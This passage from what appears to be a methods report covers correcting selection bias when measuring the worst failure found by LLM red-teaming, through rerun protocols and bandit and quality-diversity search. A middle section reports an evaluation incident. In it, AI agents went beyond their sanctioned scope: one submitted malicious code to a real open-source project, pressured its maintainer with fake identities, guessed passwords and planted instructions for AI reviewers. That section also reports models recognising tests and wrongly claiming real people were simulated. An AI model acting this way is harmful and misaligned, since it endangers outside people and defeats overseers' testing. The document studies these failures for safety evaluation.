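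If the errors are correlated and the team knows the correlations, the cut-off changes. With the runner-up at 7.5 and a correlation of 0.5, Andrews and colleagues' formula puts the cut-off at 7.0, and the corrected estimate rises from 6.9 to 7.7. The estimate is higher because the winner and runner-up shared part of their luck, so luck had less effect on which of them won.

### Why hybrid methods exist

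To prevent collapses like the one at 7.9, Andrews and colleagues proposed a hybrid estimate. It starts with an interval wide enough to cover all the candidates' true values at once, except with a small probability $\beta$. It then repeats the median calculation assuming the winner's true value lies inside this interval, which keeps the estimate inside it too. In their simulations, $\beta$ is a tenth of the permitted error, or 0.5% for a 95% interval. For 100 independent candidates, the first interval then extends 4.06 standard errors either way, from 3.9 to 12.1 in the example. With the runner-up at 7.9, the hybrid estimate is 4.1 instead of 1.2. With only two candidates, it would be 5.1. With the runner-up at 7.5 or 5, the hybrid estimate is almost the same as the original one.

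The hybrid estimate has a weaker guarantee than the conditional estimate, which is median-unbiased whichever candidate won. Averaged over the possible winners, the hybrid's chance of being too high is between 49.75% and 50.25%, but it can be further from 50% for a particular winner. A simpler method splits the permitted error between a conditional interval and a simultaneous one and takes the better of the two. Sood shows that the hybrid always beats this method, though usually not by much.

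Andrews and colleagues applied both methods to a fundraising experiment that compared 36 letters and a control letter. The best letter raised $1.52 per person and the runner-up $1.51. The conditional estimate for the winner was −$7.49, which is impossible because donations can't be negative. The hybrid estimate was $0.20, which is possible but hard to believe because the 36 letters averaged $0.92. When the top two letters are nearly tied, the hybrid estimate moves to the edge of its interval, so it depends mostly on where that edge is.

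They also ran simulations based on the same data. The uncorrected estimate was too high in almost every run, by a median of $0.61, while both corrected estimates had a median error of −$0.18. The corrections removed most of the bias but made the estimates noisier, so the typical size of the error barely changed. It was $0.61 without correction, $0.65 for the conditional method and $0.64 for the hybrid. The setting also resembles a red-teaming campaign with rare failures, because only about 20 of the roughly 930 people who got each letter gave anything. The normal approximation is poor for such data, and Andrews and colleagues suggest that this is why the corrected estimates came out somewhat low.

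### Adaptive runs and an adaptive choice

In a real campaign, the scores affect the number of runs as well as the choice of winner. Chen and Andrews (2023), in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, study experiments run in batches. After each batch, the experimenter may change the sampling, stop, or choose a different arm to report. If the experimenter makes all these decisions before the last batch begins, that batch's average for the reported arm is unbiased, regardless of how the decisions were made.

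That wastes the data from every earlier batch. But Chen and Andrews prove that an analyst who knows nothing about how the experimenter made decisions can't do better without weakening the guarantee. Analysts of human red-teaming are usually in this position, because red-teamers follow hunches they don't log.

An analyst who knows only part of the selection rule can still use some of the earlier data. Many rules depend only on the differences between the arms' averages, so adding a point to every average would leave each decision unchanged. The selection then doesn't affect the overall level of the earlier scores, and the analyst can combine that level with the last batch. ε-greedy sampling and reporting the highest average both have this property, but a rule to stop once some arm averages above 7 does not. If the analyst knows the whole rule and can write it as a set of comparisons between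 averages, they can use more of the earlier data.

Chen and Andrews simulated an ε-greedy experiment with three equally good arms and four batches of 200. They chose to report the arm with the highest average after three batches. A valid 95% interval should miss the true value 5% of the time.

| What the interval uses | Misses | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The last batch only | 5.1% | 0.310 |
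| The last batch and the overall level of earlier scores | 5.0% | 0.279 |
| All batches, with the rule known | 5.0% | 0.246 |
| All batches, by a method meant for an arm named in advance | 7.0% | 0.203 |

The last method's error rate was 7% instead of the intended 5% only because the arm was chosen using the data. For an arm named in advance, the rate was 5.3%. The excess is small, but there were only three arms to choose from.

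### Wider intervals and randomised winners

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which produces an interval for the winner's true value but no new point estimate. The method tests each possible true value and keeps those compatible with all the recorded scores. It allows for error mainly in candidates close enough to have plausibly won. With 100 independent candidates and normal noise, the interval extends about 3.5 standard errors in each direction if all the candidates are equally severe, and about 2 if one is far more severe than the rest. The errors can depend on one another in any way and need not be normal, as long as the team can bound how often each candidate's average score is far from its true value. The interval also covers the true value of the worst candidate on the list, even if that candidate is not the winner.

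Only widening the interval around the original score leaves the score too high. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, compared such intervals with ones whose centre is adjusted for selection. In a simulation with 100 equal candidates, even the narrowest valid interval centred on the winner's score was wider on average than one with an adjusted centre. The zoom correction avoids part of this problem because its intervals extend further below the score than above it.

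*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changes how the winner is chosen instead. The method picks the reported candidate at random, with odds that strongly favour high scores. The team sets how much score it is willing to give up on average, as a fraction $q$ of the spread of the scores. With 100 candidates, a spread of 2 points and $q$ at 0.1, the reported candidate scores on average at most 0.2 points below the top. A candidate at 8 is then ten times as likely to be picked as one at 7.9, and 100,000 times as likely as one at 7.5. Because the analyst knows these probabilities exactly, a smooth curve can replace the sharp cut-off that made the conditional method collapse.

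In one of their simulations, the older conditional intervals were 496% longer than the randomised ones. The zoom correction's intervals covered the true value often enough on average, but too rarely in the cases where a particular candidate won. This is consistent with Zrnic and Fithian's guarantee, which holds on average over all possible winners. A red team may dislike leaving its headline finding to a random draw, but the draw only decides which failure gets the corrected severity figure, and the team can still fix every serious failure on the list.

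### When a correction is worth making

A correction has to suit the question. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao name the two errors described earlier. The selective winner's curse is measured from the winner's own true value, and the global winner's curse from the best true value available. The two are linked by regret, which is how much the chosen option falls short of the best one:

$$\text{selective curse}-\text{global curse}=\text{regret}$$

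In the earlier campaign, which ran 100 candidates once each, these errors were 4.5 and 3.1 points, so the regret is 1.4 points. An estimate corrected perfectly for the selective curse would average 4.1, which would understate the worst failure on the list by the same 1.4 points. A team should therefore state whether its corrected figure describes the severity of the selected candidate or of the worst one on the list.

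Berman, Zhang and Zhao compared corrections in simulations of randomised experiments and found that no method was best in every case. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate. It picks the winner on one part of the data, scores it on the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the results. When the true averages differed by 0.2 standard deviations of a single outcome, cross-fitting was still best for the selective curse, but the bootstrap was better for the global curse. The bootstrap resamples the recorded data many times, repeats the selection each time and subtracts the inflation it finds. When the difference was 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was best for both curses.

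They recommend using the uncorrected averages to choose an option, though not to estimate its value, because the choice depends only on which option ranks first. Likewise, a red team that has run every candidate equally often can use the raw ranking to decide what to fix first, and apply the correction only to the figure it publishes.

Correcting the bias also adds noise, which matters when a team compares its worst failure with a limit. Suppose a developer delays release if a failure's severity is above 6. In the runner-up example, the uncorrected interval for a score of 8 starts at 6.0. With a runner-up at 7.5, the corrected interval starts at 0.5. The corrected interval better reflects the uncertainty in the data, but it gives the developer almost no help with the decision. Running that candidate a few more times would help far more than improving the formula.

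### What the logs have to contain

The methods ask for different things, and a team that wants to use one should check the requirements before the campaign starts.

| Method | Fixed candidate list? | Known selection rule? | Recorded probabilities? | Independent noise between candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | No, but candidates must form one group | No | No | Yes, in the simple form |
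| Inverse weighting | Yes | No, if the log has the probabilities | Yes, all above zero | No |
| Conditional maximum likelihood (Nie and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, exactly | No, the rule supplies them | Yes |
| Conditional and hybrid inference (Andrews and colleagues) | Yes | Yes: highest average wins, run counts set in advance | No | No, if the correlations are known |
| Last batch only (Chen and Andrews) | Yes | No, but the choice must come before the last batch | No | Yes |
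| Zoom correction (Zrnic and Fithian) | Yes | No, but it needs a valid error bound | No | No |
| Randomised winner (Bakshi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the final choice | No, if the correlations are known |

Every method except inverse weighting also needs the size of the noise, or at least a bound on it, and a team can measure the noise only by running some candidates more than once. CART runs each probe only once, so even shrinkage would need a noise estimate from outside its log.

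CART's twelve risk categories are better suited to inverse weighting because they form a fixed list and the saved counts are enough to reconstruct the Thompson sampling probabilities. The method could therefore estimate each category's failure rate, averaged over all rounds if the attacker changed during the campaign. Red-Bandit's ten attack styles are also a fixed list, but the method would work only for the ε-greedy version, because the UCB version chose styles deterministically. Neither calculation would correct the severity of the worst single failure, the figure readers of a red-teaming report are most likely to remember.

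## Measuring the worst failure again with fresh runs

A team that still has access to the target can measure the candidate again after the search ends, instead of estimating how much luck contributed to its score in the campaign's log. The new runs don't share the luck that got the candidate chosen, so their average needs no correction for selection.

### The procedure

When the search ends, the team writes down a final shortlist. For each candidate, it freezes everything a run depends on: the exact prompt or scenario, the model version, the sampling settings and any tools or files the target can use. It also freezes the scoring rule, which covers the judge and its instructions, the score that counts as a failure, and how to treat runs that crash or time out. Then it sets the number of reruns, carries out all of them and calculates the published average from those runs alone. The report can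 still give the original score as the reason for the rerun.

The invented prompt from the start of this report scored 9 on its only run but gets a refusal 19 times out of 20. Fifty fresh runs would produce 2.5 failures on average, and the average severity across all the runs would be about 1.4. About 8% of the time, the 50 runs would contain no failure, but the first transcript would still prove that the failure is possible.

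The team doesn't need to know how the search chose the candidate. Let $H$ stand for everything that happened during the search, including hunches that nobody wrote down, and let $k(H)$ be the candidate that came out of it. The fresh scores depend on which candidate the team reruns but not on how it got there, so their average $\bar Y$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar Y\mid H\right]=\mu_{k(H)}$$

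where $\mu_k$ is candidate $k$'s long-run average score, including any systematic error by the judge. This is the reasoning behind Chen and Andrews' last-batch estimate, except that here the team adds the last batch on purpose. It works equally well for a bandit, a human red-teamer or an attacker model that invents a new probe every round, since it needs no list of arms.

The equation fails if the new results influence which runs count. Stopping at the first failure brings back the stopping bias, and so does adding another 50 runs because the first 50 looked mild. The equation also fails if runs affect each other, for example when one run leaves behind files that the next one finds.

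If a candidate fails in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent reruns, a standard 95% interval for its true failure rate, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

| Failures in fresh runs | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2% to 40% |
| 5 in 50 | 4% to 21% |
| 20 in 200 | 7% to 15% |
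| 100 in 1,000 | 8% to 12% |
| 0 in 50 | 0% to 7% |

Five failures in 50 reruns are enough to rule out a failure rate of 50%, but not to distinguish 5% from 20%. Average severity can be easier to estimate precisely. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 reruns give the average to within about 0.55 points. Very rare failures are harder to measure, because a candidate that fails once in 1,000 runs will pass all 50 reruns 95% of the time. Estimating its failure rate takes thousands of reruns.

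### The worst of the reruns

Fresh runs give an unbiased estimate of a candidate's failure rate if the candidate is chosen before the runs begin. Suppose a team reruns a shortlist of ten candidates 50 times each, and each has a true failure rate of 10%. The highest of the ten measured rates will average about 17%. If the team publishes only that rate, it reintroduces the winner's curse, even though every run was fresh.

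The same thing can happen if a team reruns its candidates one at a time, starting with the top one, and stops when one holds up with at least eight failures in 50 runs. A candidate with a true failure rate of 10% has about a 12% chance of reaching eight failures. With 20 such candidates, the team has a 93% chance of finding at least one that does, and it would then report a failure rate of 16% or more.

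Publishing the results for the whole shortlist avoids this bias, as long as readers don't pick out the highest result themselves. Otherwise, the team can choose one candidate before the reruns, or measure the worst of the reruns again in a new batch. It can also apply the conditional or hybrid methods of Andrews and colleagues, because planned reruns meet the methods' requirements even when the campaign's log does not.

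### Using one batch to choose and to measure

A further batch costs more runs. SIREN, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, gets a choice and a measurement out of the same data by splitting it many times. Its setting is prompt tuning, where a program searches for the instructions that make a model most accurate on a benchmark. Once the search is over, SIREN freezes the shortlist of prompts and tests them all on questions that the search did not use. The calculation then goes as follows:

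1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Use the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, with larger weights for higher scores.
3. Take the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half.
4. Repeat for ten random splits and average the results.

Within each split, SIREN uses separate questions to set the weights and to measure the result. But a question used to set the weights in one split can be used to measure the result in another, so the ten results aren't independent and their spread would give a misleading margin of error. SIREN instead gets its confidence interval from a bootstrap that randomly reweights the questions.

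Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 open models, two tuning programs, four budgets and two subjects, mathematics and law. They compared it with reporting the highest score on the shortlist. For each pairing of subject and tuning program, the highest score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of it.

This comparison favors SIREN, because the reference is the long-run value of SIREN's own weighted average. When the researchers compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Both were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether tuning had helped. So most of the apparent bias arose because the two figures are estimates of different quantities.

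The two differ because of the weights. Each prompt's weight is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is 1 in the main experiments. A prompt with 40% accuracy therefore gets only 1.11 times the weight of one with 30%, and the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A red team that used these settings for failure rates would report roughly the average rate of its shortlist as the rate of its worst failure. On a ten-point severity scale, the same $\tau$ would favor the highest-scoring prompts much more, since a three-point lead multiplies the weight by 20.

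Lowering $\tau$ moves the figure towards the worst candidate, but the interval becomes less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations, intervals meant to cover the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when each split picked a single winner, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% when each split weighted the candidates. Different splits can also pick different winners, and the average then describes the selection rule rather than any one failure. I would use SIREN to report how bad a campaign's findings tend to be, but not how bad a particular transcript is. Its guarantees also apply only once the shortlist is frozen, and the paper leaves fully open-ended search to future work.

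How should a team divide its reruns among the candidates? Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, study this for experiments with two treatments and a control group, where the experimenter wants to pick the better treatment and estimate its effect. Picking well requires a fairly even split between the treatments. Estimating well requires giving most of the participants the treatment that will win. MUSE treats both as a single problem, minimising the squared error between the winner's estimated effect $\hat\tau_{\hat w}$ and the better treatment's true effect $\tau_{\max}$. If the estimate is unbiased whichever treatment wins, this error has two parts:

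$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\tau_{\hat w}-\tau_{\max})^2\right]=\Delta^2\cdot P(\text{wrong pick})+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau_{\hat w}\mid\hat w)\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two true effects. If two candidate failures differ by 2 points of severity, picking the wrong one adds 4 to the squared error. If they differ by 0.2 points, a wrong pick adds only 0.04, so telling them apart isn't worth many reruns.

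The best split depends on the gap and the noise, which nobody knows in advance. MUSE therefore estimates both from a pilot and plans the remaining runs. It then pools all the data and subtracts an estimate of the winner's selection bias, using a formula for normally distributed scores. For two equally severe candidates with equally precise averages, the formula subtracts 0.56 standard errors.

In simulations with 300 to 1,500 participants, a third of them in the pilot, MUSE performed nearly as well as a design given the true gap and noise. The plain fresh-run design picks the winner from the pilot and then tests only that treatment. It needed no bias correction, but it picked the wrong treatment more often than MUSE. Its squared error was also larger, because its estimate left out the pilot data. Without its bias correction, MUSE had an even smaller squared error, but also a substantial bias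 that did not disappear in larger experiments.

MUSE's reasoning applies well to deciding how to allocate reruns. For the published figure, the plain design seems better to me because readers don't have to trust a bias formula. MUSE's formula also assumes normally distributed scores, which a candidate that rarely fails doesn't produce.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published an unusually thorough set of reruns of a severe failure. The failure occurred in a cyber evaluation, not a red-teaming campaign, so nobody was adjusting the task to provoke bad behaviour. But AISI singled out the worst run afterwards, and a reader who hears only about that run can't tell whether the failure would happen again, as with the highest-scoring result of a campaign.

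UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an evaluation in which AI agents, built on seven models, had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of those runs were by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

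Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure counts much milder conduct along with the worst. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the worst transcript in depth and then the other eight. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in six of those eight the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. Quoting "9 of 43" next to a description of the fake identities would overstate how often the model went that far.

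The 21% estimate has other weaknesses. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Some runs had faulty instructions that put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 got such instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. AISI also halted the evaluation when its security team discovered the attack, and stopping at that point may have raised the rate slightly.

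XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic rated the worst run about as serious as another Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software index. That incident was one of four that Anthropic described in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says its search for such cases eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. Equally serious failures can come from pools of very different sizes, so readers can't infer how frequent a worst case is from how serious it is.

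### Replays from just before the attack

AISI could not repeat the worst run without putting real people at risk again. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) instead replayed it in simulation, starting when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces earlier text with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of the run up to that moment and let it continue for up to 50 turns. Another model, with no internet access, made up realistic responses to its commands.

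They then edited the summary to see what would make the model stop. Each edit suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. With all 16, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every replay. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25.

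The researchers also questioned the model directly. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its rate of attack didn't fall. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to what it would do, and a team that questioned the model instead of doing reruns would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

These replays rule out one explanation of the incident, that the model was about to stop and an unlucky last step led it to attack. If that were so, many of the 25 continuations would have stopped. However, the replays do not repeat the incident exactly. Even the version with no other edits replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" for a real person. Preparing an attack also counted as "kept attacking", even if the model didn't carry it out. Claude Opus 5 both simulated the environment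 and classified the results, so any systematic error it made would recur in every replay.

### Why the starting point matters

A replay resamples only what happens after its starting point. All 25 replays share the earlier part of the transcript, including the false starts and chance discoveries that led the model to this maintainer.

The effect on the measured rate is easy to work out. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a run from the very beginning ends in an attack, and let $p_t$ be the chance once its first $t$ steps are known. Over all runs, $p_t$ averages $p_0$. But a run with a higher $p_t$ is more likely to end in an attack, so among the runs that do,

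$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_t\mid\text{attack}\right]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_t^2\right]}{p_0}\ \ge\ p_0$$

The inequality holds because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. Suppose one run in 40 reaches a situation where the model always attacks, and the model never attacks in the other 39. The true rate from the start is 2.5%, but every replay from that situation ends in an attack. The replays are fresh runs, and their average is an unbiased estimate of the attack rate from that situation. But the team chose the situation because of how the original run ended, so the selection bias is now in the choice of starting point instead of the score.

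According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two October reports, recognising harm early reduced attacks, and attacks that had begun almost never stopped. If so, most of the uncertainty about the outcome lies before the point where the replays began.

Restarting a run late in the transcript takes less compute and allows a controlled comparison in which only the edits differ. A team has to start from the beginning to measure how often the failure occurs. If it has enough compute, it could also restart from several points along the transcript. A sharp rise in the failure rate between two of those points would show where the run went wrong.

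### A hundred similar tasks

Rerunning one task from the start would still give a rate for that task only. To find out how widely the behaviour occurs, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges written by an automated pipeline. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported results from this kind of test for three OpenAI models. Each challenge names a permitted target and begins with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how far each model went, from investigating an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. These are the rates for the last stage:

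| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5's severe behaviour was therefore not a one-off that vanished on repetition. The measurements of how often it occurs still disagree widely:

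| Measurement of Mythos 5 | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsanctioned action, original evaluation | 9 of 43 runs | 11% to 35% |
| Continued attack, replays with 16 edits | 25 of 25 | 87% to 100% |
| Continued attack, replays with 16 edits and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 | 4% to 30% |
| Attempted delivery, 100 simulated tasks | 60% of 500 runs | 50% to 70% |

(The first interval treats the runs as independent, which they weren't. The last is a cautious one that counts the five runs of each task as a single observation. With 500 fully independent runs it would be 56% to 64%.)

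None of these figures is a corrected version of another. Attempted delivery is a more serious act than many of those in the first row, yet it was far more common in the simulated tasks. The summary of failed attempts may have pushed the model towards desperate methods, or the simulated world may have put fewer obstacles in its way. The published results don't separate these explanations. The 100 tasks imitate the kind of situation in which the incident occurred, so the 60% rate applies to such tasks, not to cybersecurity work in general.

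The effect of the starting point is clearest in the other models. When Järviniemi and colleagues placed GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 partway through Mythos 5's transcript, all three frequently continued the attack, even under edits that led them to say it would harm real people. On the 100 tasks, the same models attempted delivery in 0% to 1% of runs. Some of the gap arises because the replays used a looser definition of attacking. But a model that rarely or never attempts delivery on its own can still continue an attack that another model has begun.

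If runs were independent, 0 in 300 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, and 0 in 500 with up to 0.8%. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than harm or scope, so it might do worse on tasks where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low because in 153 of its 200 runs it used up its one-million-token context before reaching the turn limit, which gave it less opportunity to attack. A team that freezes its scoring rule should decide in advance how to count such runs.

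The same model can also look very different in another set of simulations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an earlier Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. AISI and Anthropic both found an improvement, but the newer model looks almost harmless only on AISI's tasks.

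### Models that recognise the test

Anthropic and AISI agree that the newer Claude models attacked less, but they differ on why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. More reruns in the same simulation would not settle this. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, they would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it is suspicious.

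The measured rate may be too high if a model attacks because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects nobody to get hurt, or too low if a model holds back because it suspects its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both suspicions in the models' written reasoning. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret, and they left the model out of their main analysis of the replays. The share was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others.

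Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Excluding those runs would change its 60% rate by little more than a percentage point at most. The later Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often, so AISI does not attribute their lower rates to better alignment. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model suspects, though. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. It may have had suspicions it didn't write down, or the question itself may have prompted them.

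The incident is a strong argument against discarding reruns in which the model says that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people while it was attacking them. It often gave bad reasons, such as that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often one of its models showed such beliefs in ordinary internal use. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings aren't real. For a severity figure, that means keeping every planned rerun in the average and reporting beside it how many transcripts mention a test.

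## Where model failures differ from a fixed set of arms

The bandit theorems assume that the arms exist before the search begins, that each arm's average payoff stays fixed, and that the sampler can return to any arm. Ten attack styles chosen in advance can meet these conditions, but most prompts that an attacker model writes during a campaign can't. The worst failure in a red-teaming report usually comes from one of those prompts.

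### Prompts that run only once

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate prompts. A language model mutates and combines earlier prompts, the target answers each new one, and a moderation model scores the answer from 0 to 1. Each search starts from 50 prompts and ends after 2,000 evaluations. The program discards any generated prompt that it has already tested, so each prompt runs only once.

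In bandit terms, the search creates 2,000 arms and pulls each of them once. Pursuit then causes no downward bias, because a prompt's score can't affect how many runs it gets, and each score is right on average. But the top-scoring prompt is never rerun, so the reported worst failure keeps the full upward bias of a maximum over single runs. If all 2,000 prompts were equally severe and the noise were normal, the top score would be 3.4 standard deviations too high on average. Shelar and Desell summarise each search by the mean of its 50 highest scores. Under the same assumptions, that mean would still be 2.3 standard deviations too high on average, because all 50 were selected for their high scores. They list repeated sampling of responses as future work.

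They did have repeated scores for some prompts in an archive of 3,139 that they pooled from five earlier searches, but they kept only the highest score for each. Averaging two scores gives an unbiased estimate, while taking the higher one overestimates by 0.56 standard deviations on average. They used the archive to tune how the program groups prompts, so none of their severity figures comes from it, but a team that merges its logs this way will inflate its own severity figures.

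Some bandit theory covers arms that appear during the search. In *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015), the sampler can pull an arm it already knows or draw a new one, whose average payoff comes from a fixed distribution called the reservoir. The best split between new arms and repeat pulls depends on how common very good arms are. This is described by a number $\beta$, where the chance that a new arm is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible one shrinks like $\varepsilon^\beta$. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the constant in front is 1, about one new arm in ten comes within 0.1 of the best when $\beta$ is 1, but only one in 1,000 when $\beta$ is 3. A red team would have to guess $\beta$, because it depends on the most severe failures, and the team has seen few or none of those.

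*Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018) calls a strategy "non-recalling" if it never returns to an arm after leaving it. The number of pulls an arm gets then depends only on its own results, so each arm is a separate stopping problem. The team will underestimate the severity of prompts it drops after mild early results and overestimate the severity of prompts it keeps testing until they reach some threshold. Shelar and Desell's search is the extreme case, with one pull per arm.

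When the number of arms is unlimited, "the worst failure" may not be a sensible target. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) instead studies how to find an arm in the top fraction of the reservoir from which arms are drawn. A red team would similarly claim that a failure is among the worst 1% of what this attacker writes. A batch of 299 independent prompts has a 95% chance of containing at least one such failure, though the team would still need to rerun the prompts to identify it.

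In these models, every new arm is an independent draw from the same reservoir, so one arm's result gives no information about another arm's average. A search that generates new prompts from old ones violates this independence by design.

### Lucky elites

Quality-diversity search is a closer match, because its new solutions descend from earlier ones. It looks for a varied collection of good solutions. Its most common algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possibilities into a grid of cells, keeps the best solution found so far in each cell, and modifies these stored solutions to make new candidates. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming with a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell, and a judge compares the target's response to the new prompt with its response to the cell's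 current one. The search keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe response.

Roboticists have known for years that this rule goes wrong when scores are noisy. Flageat and Cully (2020) warned in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* that a mediocre solution with a lucky score stays in the archive and that later solutions may never replace it. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extract-QD Framework* that only an even luckier solution can displace a lucky one, so the recorded scores can climb to unrealistic levels over time.

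A rough calculation shows how large this could be in red-teaming. Rainbow Teaming ran for 2,000 iterations on 100 cells, or about 20 candidates per cell. If an archive of that size stores scores, visits cells evenly and draws equally severe prompts, each elite's score will average 1.87 standard deviations too high after 20 candidates. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is 3.7 points, and it affects every cell, not just the top one. The archive's average score would rise throughout the search even though no prompt was worse than any other.

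Several robotics experiments found inflation of this kind. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), MAP-Elites had higher recorded scores than a rival algorithm on a simulated hopping task, but its solutions scored lower when the researchers ran them again, probably because a solution could enter the archive after a single good episode. Comparing attack algorithms by their recorded top scores carries the same risk of favoring the one with noisier results.

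Luck can also inflate the number of findings. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) reports an archive of 2,937 robot behaviours when each controller got one evaluation, compared with 1,957 when each got five. Rerunning each stored controller 100 times shrank the archives considerably. Part of the apparent variety came from noise putting controllers in the wrong cells. Rainbow Teaming avoids this error because it picks the cell before it writes the prompt. It can still overcount the cells in which the target has a serious weakness, since one lucky response is enough to make the target look weak there.

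The usual check in this field is to rerun every solution in the archive. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the original an "illusory archive" and the one rebuilt from the reruns a "corrected archive". *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) defines a "max-fitness loss", the normalised gap between the best recorded score and the best average after reruns. A red team could publish the same measure. The two scores in it may belong to different solutions, so the loss is closer to the global winner's curse than to the selective one.

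Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, build their corrected archive from the median of 512 reruns. Using the median would be harmful in red-teaming. The invented prompt from earlier scores a 9 once in 20 runs but has a median of 1, so the median would hide its failure completely. A red team should use the average instead.

Other methods remove luck while the search is still running. Extract-ME, proposed by Flageat, Huber and colleagues, uses a quarter of its evaluations for reruns. In a batch of 128, it tests 96 new solutions and retests 32 from the archive, favoring those ranked highest in their cells. Each cell holds up to eight solutions, so a runner-up can take over if the top solution's estimated score drops. Extract-ME matched or beat the best earlier method on each standard benchmark they tried. An older method, adaptive sampling, lets a new solution replace an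 elite only if it is still ahead after as many evaluations as the elite has had. Both methods restore the reruns that the bandit results rely on. The winner's average still tends to be somewhat too high, because the archive keeps whatever scores best.

A third approach, Deep-Grid, avoids reruns by keeping many solutions in each cell and treating them as approximate repeats of one another. This works if similar solutions have similar true scores. That is doubtful for prompts, because a small change in wording can turn a refusal into compliance.

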